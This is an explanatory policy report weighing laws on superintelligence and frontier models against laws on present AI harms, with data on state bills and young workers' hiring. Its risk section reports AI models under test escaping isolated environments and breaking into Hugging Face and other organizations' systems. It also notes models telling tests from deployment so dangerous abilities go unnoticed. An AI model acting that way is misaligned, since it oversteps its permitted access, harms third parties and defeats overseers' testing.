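# Legislating for Superintelligence or for AI at Work Today: How Policymakers Choose Between Future and Present AI Risks

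## What are policymakers choosing between?

Lawmakers are writing two kinds of law on artificial intelligence (AI). Some bills deal with machines that do not exist yet but might outperform people at nearly everything. Others deal with what AI already does to workers, customers and children. Both kinds appeared in the United States in September 2026. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. The bill faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A week later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law requiring employers who announce a mass layoff to disclose whether AI is a substantial cause (text in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, 2026).

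A legislature can address both kinds of risk, but hearings, expert staff and floor votes are scarce, and Congress has struggled to agree even on AI rules much milder than the Sanders bill. In federal systems, a national law can also displace state or local laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Depending on how Congress words a preemption clause, a national law about one kind of risk could also end the states' work on the other.

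The choice is pressing because AI is advancing quickly. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which used evidence published before December 2025, found that agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the best agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, and they do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. They still make things up, and developers cannot yet guarantee that they will behave as intended.

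### Transformative AI, superintelligence and the singularity

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not its intelligence, so software that did most office work as well as an ordinary competent employee, cheaply and around the clock, might well qualify. President Donald Trump was predicting transformative AI when he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI will be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

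Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive fields. Small differences in how a statute words the definition matter a good deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition that Common Dreams quoted three weeks later requires an AI to exceed people across "most domains". A system that equals people at many tasks meets the earlier definition but not the later one, and a prosecutor in late 2026 could plausibly argue that products already on sale meet the earlier one. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

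Trump has muddied the vocabulary further by directing his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which extends the term even to spam filters. Newsom responded with an executive order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at California's state agencies, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

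The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that no one can predict beforehand what follows. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intellect far behind. Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition his readers often leave out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected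 people to have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and argued that existing models of the world would fail after the singularity.

Good's argument depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or if progress has to wait for chips, electricity and slow physical experiments, the chain of improvements slows to a stop. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Casar has said that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", a newer name for the loop Good described.

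Superintelligence, the singularity and transformative AI are easily confused, and a law that confuses them can go wrong. Superintelligence might arrive slowly, over decades and in full view of regulators, without a singularity. Transformative AI might arrive without superintelligence, and a law that only banned superintelligence would then do nothing about the resulting upheaval.

### Automation and augmentation

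Laws about AI at work depend on another pair of terms, automation and augmentation. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means that a machine helps with a task that a person still does or decides. Both terms describe tasks, and a job consists of several tasks.

A customer service agent at an electricity company explains bills, replies to complaints, decides on refunds and logs her calls. If software tells callers what they owe without involving her, it has automated that task. It may also automate the call log, which she probably won't mind losing. If it drafts replies to complaints for her to correct and send, it is augmenting her work.

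Refunds are harder to classify. Suppose the software recommends a refund and the agent approves it. The decision is hers as long as she reads the case. But if her employer raises her quota until she approves several hundred a day at a glance, the software is deciding refunds. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny automation bias. An employer can therefore formally comply with a rule that a human must make the final decision even when the task has in effect been automated. Assistance can also erode the skill it supports. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, describes a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumors during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI.

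The split into tasks does not determine whether the agent keeps her job. If software does the tasks that fill half of her working hours, the company might employ half as many agents. It might instead keep them all and answer the phone faster, or cut its prices, win customers and hire. Economists disagree about the combined effect across an economy. Some expect new jobs to offset the lost ones, while others expect widespread automation to reduce both employment and wages.

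### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The survey by Bengio and colleagues is itself an example, since its half-hour figure for programming tasks was badly out of date before the end of the year.

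The pace of research explains only part of the delay. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Their pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a system will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

Evidence about present risks is also scarce. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted recent reports that employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for cutting staff, but existing law did not specifically require employers to identify layoffs driven by AI, so officials had no systematic count of them. The new California notices should supply one, and the state's employment department must publish quarterly summaries. The dilemma is milder than it sounds for laws of this sort, because a duty to report imposes a fairly small burden if the worry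 proves unfounded, and it produces the evidence that a later law would need.

Reporting works much less well for a harm that arrives all at once, because conclusive data arrives only with the harm itself. The risk of waiting depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and how easily people can undo the effects of a technology or a law. If they can undo most of the damage, waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more. Otherwise, waiting may eliminate that choice. The same reasoning applies to laws, since one with an expiry date is easier to undo than a ban that industries and agencies have organized themselves around.

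### Premature, delayed and misdirected law

A law is premature if lawmakers fix its terms before they understand its subject, so that it misses its target or blocks benefits. Even careful lawmakers can make this mistake with compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. Legislators use these thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which made sense while larger training runs were the main source of better models. Bengio and colleagues found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation when the model is in use. A model below the threshold can now outperform one above it. If legislators write the number into a statute they seldom revise, the law will keep classifying models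 by a measure that becomes less informative each year.

A delayed law comes after the harm has happened or become hard to undo. Open-weight models are the clearest example in AI. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove safeguards from them more easily than from a system the developer runs itself. A licensing rule that takes effect a month after a dangerous release will bind the next developer but won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

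Lawmakers sometimes try to avoid both errors by writing a trigger into law, a condition that activates a duty or power once it is met. Some AI companies have adopted "if-then" safety commitments that work the same way. Triggers help only if someone can tell when the condition has been met, which is harder if a model behaves differently during testing.

A law can also be well timed but aimed at the wrong risk. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect of AI on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. If employers are mainly leaving posts unfilled, mass-layoff notices will capture very little of that decline. California's legislators evidently saw this problem. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that earlier drafts required employers to report when they stopped hiring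 for a position because of AI, while the enacted version instead calls for a state study by January 2028. Legislators focused on the distant future can also target the wrong risk, since a ban on superintelligence would not stop a criminal gang from using a moderately capable model.

### From observed to conjectured risk

AI risks are better understood as lying on a scale than as either "present-day" or "speculative", the two categories used in much of the argument over AI law. The scale runs from harms that people have already recorded to harms that they infer from models, laboratory studies and theory. A risk's place on it shows lawmakers what kind of evidence there is for the risk, but not how bad the harm would be. A well-documented harm may be small, and a conjectured one may be enormous or may never happen. Risks also move along the scale, sometimes within months.

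Chatbot harm to minors is closer to an observed risk than a predicted one. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families have brought similar cases. Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, and researchers have found that some of these products may foster dependence or encourage dangerous actions. Evidence about users in general is thinner and mixed. According to Inside Privacy, some studies link heavy use with loneliness, while others find the opposite or no measurable effect. How often chatbots cause tragedies is still disputed.

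Job loss is a little further along the scale and spans more of it than political debate tends to reflect. Demand for some junior workers has already fallen, although researchers still disagree about how much of the fall AI explains, while mass unemployment is a forecast. A politician who talks about "AI taking jobs" may mean either, and a notice requirement that suits the current problem would do little about mass unemployment.

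AI-run cyberattack has moved the furthest from future risk toward present risk in 2026. According to Inside Privacy, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI mostly to prepare attacks at the start of the year, and AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other publicly available services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* also lists three incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations from third-party test environments, and one at Meta. None of the companies set out to attack these victims. The scenario of a criminal deliberately using such models against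 a hospital network or a power grid is still mostly extrapolation, but it is now much closer to what has already happened.

Loss of human control is one of the more conjectural risks. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence from 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Experts differ widely on how likely it is. In the July break-in, which is also relevant to cyberattack risk, agents operated for a while outside the limits their developer had set. This fits only part of the definition, because OpenAI could still end the test and investigate. Evidence on whether a more capable system could prevent people from regaining control is still limited to theory and laboratory work.

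## What have legislatures passed so far, and what moved them?

Most AI laws that American legislatures have passed deal with harms people have already suffered, such as faked nude images and chatbots that discuss suicide with children. A few state laws deal with catastrophes that a frontier model might cause. Congress has done little about either kind of risk. Its main AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026, by the startup advocacy group Engine).

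### How many laws there are

State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2024 they had introduced 634 and enacted 99, so the number of bills introduced nearly doubled while the number enacted rose by about 45%.

MultiState tracks legislation for paying clients, and its definition of "AI-related" reflects their range of interests. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts rules for AI companies, but also study committees, budget items for AI education, laws on facial recognition and driverless cars, and "right to compute" laws, which protect access to computing power. Its figures imply a pass rate of 12%, but the real rate is slightly higher because MultiState counts a New York bill that goes through both chambers in parallel versions as two bills introduced but only one law.

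New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts data-center laws separately from AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-center laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025. The center counted 159 AI laws in all of 2025, 15 more than MultiState did. In *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for protections for children, counted only 84 over almost the same six months of 2026, even though it included bills that had passed but not yet become law.

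The trackers have not yet published totals for the whole of 2026. The latest figure is the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted, which Niparko (2026) quotes in *AI Regulation in 2026*, a blog post from late November. The 280 is nearly double MultiState's 144, but the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the conference uses a broader definition, not that lawmaking doubled. On the NYU center's list, states were behind their 2025 pace in July, and in 2025 they added only 38 AI laws in the second half of the year. If they added about as many this time, the center's total for 2026 will be close to 150. California may push it higher, since Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him by the end of September, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New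 Privacy and AI Laws* (2026).

### What the laws are about

These totals make state regulation look heavier than it is. Of the 144 laws on MultiState's list for 2025, 27 contain no duties and 22 apply only to public bodies. Another 67 restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) and mostly bind the people who make or share them. Only the remaining 28 put specific duties on companies that develop or use AI, and most of these laws cover a single industry or product.

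Frontier models account for a small share of bills by any count. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put them at 2.9% of the bills it classified, compared with 3.8% for chatbots, 8.8% for health and 9.6% for employment. Chatbots then moved quickly up the agenda, as enacted laws show.

| Topic | Laws enacted in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 of 144 (46%) | no separate count | MultiState |
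| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 of 109 (13%) | Brennen |
| Companies using AI in health care | 5 of 136 (4%), by November | at least 6 of 109 (6%), on health insurers alone | MultiState for 2025, Brennen for 2026 |
| Data centers | 37, in addition to 159 AI laws | 28, in addition to 109 AI laws | Brennen |
| Frontier-model safety | 2 of 144 (1%) | 1 passed, in Illinois | MultiState for 2025, Transparency Coalition for 2026 |

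Shares like these depend on how harms are classified. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the harms of AI into six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. They warn that the categories overlap. A company that uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product may collect personal data to do so, raise what some customers pay, and charge one racial group more than another. A law against this practice could count under privacy, economic harm, or bias.

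Curl and Rozenshtein discuss sexual deepfakes under misinformation, next to fake campaign material. But the victim of such an image suffers even if nobody who sees it believes it is real, so a legislator could just as easily file a law against it under psychological harm. Because deepfake laws make up nearly half of the 2025 total, moving the sexual ones could change which harm lawmakers seem to care about most. Data-center laws are also hard to classify, because many of them concern electricity bills or water, and Curl and Rozenshtein leave out environmental harm. A tally that used their scheme might miss these laws altogether.

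None of the six categories separates present harms from future ones either. A law on security threats might address hacking today or a future system that nobody can shut down. Finding out how legislatures have divided their time between the two requires reading the laws. Of these, the frontier-model laws focus the most on future harms.

### What the frontier-model laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template. They apply to developers of frontier models, which Mondaq (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and they place the main duties on the largest developers. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* (2026) gives a $500 million revenue cutoff for a law starting in January 2027, evidently New York's, and California uses the same figure. SB 53 has applied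 since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Illinois law as enacted by early August.

California's SB 53 mainly requires the developers it covers to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practices. According to Mondaq, it must also cover internal governance and third-party assessment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

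SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use yet. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The models involved in OpenAI's July break-in were still being tested, which shows why lawmakers might want the law to cover such models.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents. New York gives them 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A regulator who learns of a dangerous failure after two weeks may still be able to warn other developers, but probably can't do much to contain it.

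Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. These audits could catch a company that skips tests it promised to run, but they would do less about a company that promised very little, because the developer writes the standard.

The penalties are small next to the companies' revenue. SB 53 set a maximum of $1 million per violation. The final terms agreed for New York's RAISE Act set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Another California law, AB 316, could cost a developer more after a disaster. According to MultiState's summary, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

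In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Like California's layoff notices, these laws also ease the evidence dilemma. The obvious objection is that a disclosure law doesn't stop a dangerous release. A developer that publishes an adequate framework, follows it and reports its incidents has met the core of the template, whatever its model can do. Engine has the opposite concern, that the shared template may suit the biggest developers but will also affect startups that build on their models.

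How much the laws achieve will also depend on enforcement. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and other laws. It appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), and it was still hiring lawyers in late November.

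### What Washington has done

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and the White House has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework, essentially a list of requests to Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's aims as protecting children, preventing electricity costs from surging, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI. None of these aims concerns catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

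In June the administration moved somewhat toward addressing frontier AI when Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share models with the government for cybersecurity testing before public release. Mondaq notes that the order, like the state laws, relies on safety standards for frontier developers, but makes them voluntary.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed much stronger powers than those in the state laws on frontier models, which rely on publication, reports and (in Illinois) audits. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, an under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organizations to assess AI companies, with requirements that depend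 on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, is narrower. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. This is feasible for a model running on the developer's own servers, but it is much harder to see how a developer could comply for an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it.

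In late September Trump instead signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It left room for future regulation but mostly contained voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In the Senate, Sanders has proposed the permanent ban on superintelligence. As of early December, members had not agreed on which of these ideas should go into a final law.

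### Europe, China and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act covers both present and future risks. It bans some uses of AI, puts duties on "high-risk" systems and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. European legislators therefore settled much of the balance between the two agendas in a single negotiation, although they have since moved to delay some of the duties. China has no single AI statute. Its regulators have issued binding rules one subject at a time, including recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and public chatbots, and providers of many chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch. That requirement partly reflects Beijing's concern with political content, so it is a poor guide to safety licensing elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. It covers "high-impact" uses, labels for generated content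 and safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

American states, by contrast, have turned away from broad laws and passed narrower ones on particular products. Colorado passed the best-known broad American law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

### Incidents, and bills that were ready

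An incident can persuade legislators to act, but they act much faster if someone has already written the bill. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together.

After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, California and New York passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Both laws require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Brennen finds that most of the 14 companion-chatbot laws of 2026 build on these two. Six of the 14 passed in states with Democratic governors and eight in states with Republican governors. Later laws go further. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. A New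 York law of October 2026 bans a list of "unsafe" features for users under 18, including chatbots that claim to have emotions.

Lawmakers can pass precautionary laws on frontier models without a disaster. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan published a draft with safety frameworks and incident reports on June 4, before the Hugging Face break-in in July. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both appeared that month, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. The break-in may have made lawmakers bolder, since the June draft centered on transparency and reporting, according to Mondaq, while the bill that followed included a power to halt development.

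Tragedy does not guarantee a law, even when a bill has sponsors from both parties. An Ohio bill would let the state investigate AI developers whose systems encourage suicide or violence. It is one of eight AI bills waiting in a single House committee, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. The committee's Republican chairman says that none of them is ready and that he doesn't want laws that need immediate repair. A Democratic sponsor blames the technology industry's political influence.

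### The September call to slow down

A researcher resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him that month.

Trump answered two days later by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". His question is a good one, but it can support the opposite conclusion. People who warn against their own product usually lose money by it, which is a reason to take the warning more seriously. However, executives may not lose much from a slowdown that also binds all their rivals, and large companies can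 absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the executives' motives don't settle whether the risk is real.

Before the end of the month, they were in Washington endorsing what Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as an approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight. The call for government help in slowing down had turned into a voluntary accord, which was much less burdensome for the signers than the FRONTIER Act would have been.

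The legislative calendar also made a quick law less likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one more week in session before its break for the midterm elections. California's legislature had already finished its session on August 31. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI bill in October, during her reelection campaign and amid warnings about existential risk. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that it was the bill on chatbots and children. The bill awaiting her signature addressed a present risk, even though alarm about future risks had helped create the opportunity for AI legislation.

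### Preemption and pressure on the states

Republicans in Congress have twice failed to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that a group of senators had proposed in the 2025 budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome". The order directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also named kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centers.

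The pressure may have reduced the number of states willing to act. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier. But ten of the states without one were still in session, and Brennen found no clear sign that money explained the difference. States without new AI laws stood to receive an average of $920.9 million in broadband funds, against $742.2 million for those with them, as one would expect if the threat had worked. But moving California alone to the other group reverses the order, to $779.6 million for states without new laws and $873.7 million for those with them, so the pattern is weak evidence. Party control doesn't explain much either, since about 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had passed AI laws.

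It is unclear whether Trump's exemptions steered states toward laws on children and data centers. Chatbot laws multiplied, but the lawsuits and existing models would probably have produced many of them anyway, as Brennen acknowledges. The number of data-center laws rose only from 27 to 28, but their content changed. For years states had mostly offered data centers tax breaks, but in 2026 states under both parties passed laws to protect electricity customers from price increases or to add oversight. The exemption made such laws safer to pass, but rising electricity bills are reason enough to pass them.

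The Computer & Communications Industry Association argues for a national law because companies working across state lines face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards, which raise costs and create legal uncertainty (CCIA, 2026). In Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026), Gabe Maldoff, a lawyer who advises companies, says an advantage of state-by-state lawmaking is that states have responded to new technology faster than the EU, though it leaves people's protections dependent on where they live.

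The federal bills differ on how much they would override state law. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted certain state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's rewrite would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Illinois could keep its audits under her version but might lose them under a full preemption clause.

Governors of both parties have proposed dividing AI regulation between Congress and the states. On November 22, the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle risks of national and international scope and to let states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This would ease the competition for legislators' time, because different legislatures would handle different risks. It would also leave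 frontier models to Congress, which has not yet managed to regulate them.

### Lobbyists

Technology companies lobby for different things. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models but endorsed the Illinois law, which it described as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set a national standard. A company that already publishes safety documents gives up little by supporting a law that requires its competitors to do the same. Use-specific laws put most of the compliance work on businesses that have no such documents, including insurers, employers and startups that build chatbots on other companies' models.

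In California, the labor federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. The state chamber of commerce led the opposition, arguing that its definitions were too broad. Newsom signed the bill on the last day allowed. Transparency Coalition says its experts advised lawmakers who wrote bills in more than 25 states during the first half of 2026, mostly on protections for children. Advocacy on frontier AI is more recent. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, launched a seven-figure campaign only in the first week of December.

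### Voters

A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, found that 64% of Americans think AI has developed "too fast". In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, a majority of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in how they voted.

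These majorities will make it easier to hold hearings than to pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto, so a frontier AI law in 2027 will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. The states may move first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, a gain of six, and thirteen new attorneys general will take office in January.

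*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that public worry leads to preventive law. It compares American election returns with federal disaster spending and finds that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $15 or so in future damage. A politician who responds to these incentives will spend too little on prevention.

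Healy and Malhotra's findings apply only partly to AI. A law on superintelligence resembles disaster preparedness, and a law on chatbots resembles disaster relief because it responds to victims whom voters can name. But Healy and Malhotra studied spending, and voters notice relief money, while a chatbot law pays nobody. Floods and hurricanes also happen often enough for voters to learn how much preparation helps, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe on that scale. The study's result also concerns the president's party, while most AI laws come from state legislators.

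They also found that voters fail to reward preparedness, which is different from punishing it. A preventive law can still pass if it carries little political risk for the politicians who back it. SB 53 and its successors fit that description because they impose paperwork on a few wealthy companies and need only a small staff to enforce. Stopping a profitable model because of a risk that most people have never seen would be politically harder. The exit poll is weak evidence of how voters would respond, because its question combined AI with data centers, which many voters may associate with their electricity bills.

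## What would it mean to regulate automation and augmentation at work?

Economists studying payroll records, hiring data, labor force surveys and job advertisements have found little sign of mass layoffs from AI. But several have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do. This is difficult for legislators to address, because most employment law protects people who already have a job.

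### What researchers have measured

The most closely watched American figures come from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

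Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, the exposed occupations had 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs in the exposed occupations.

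Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace their own effort. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations using Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models, which separates requests that hand over a task from exchanges in which the user and the model work on it together. In occupations where people mostly worked together with the model, employment was flat or rising.

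The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris measured hiring by combining administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews's *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. This gap shrinks with age, from 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties to 3.8 for those over 50. Among software developers in their twenties, permanent hires fell by 42%.

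French workers also left permanent jobs less often. Departures of people in their twenties fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations, so hiring probably fell partly because firms had fewer leavers to replace. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms surveyed used AI intensively. Hiring of young people had done worse at those firms than at others, but their total headcount had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. French law makes it hard to end a permanent contract, which encourages firms to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

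Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion from labor force surveys covering January 2006 to August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives the hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to AI substitution.

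The largest estimate, a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 4.5% fewer than the 33.4 million there would have been if employment had kept growing on its 2005 to 2019 path.

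### Why the results differ

These researchers measured different things, so a 19% gap between two groups of young workers, a 28% fall in permanent hires and a 1.5 million shortfall against an earlier trend could all result from the same modest change in hiring.

The comparison group matters most. American jobs with little exposure to AI took on more young people after 2022, which widened the gap with more exposed jobs, while the equivalent Canadian jobs hired fewer. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points to American tariffs, abrupt changes in immigration and rapid population growth, all of which could have hurt young people in shops and restaurants as much as in offices. If so, they would hide an effect of AI in Canada. In the United States, a boom in jobs that need a person on site could instead have made office work look worse than it was.

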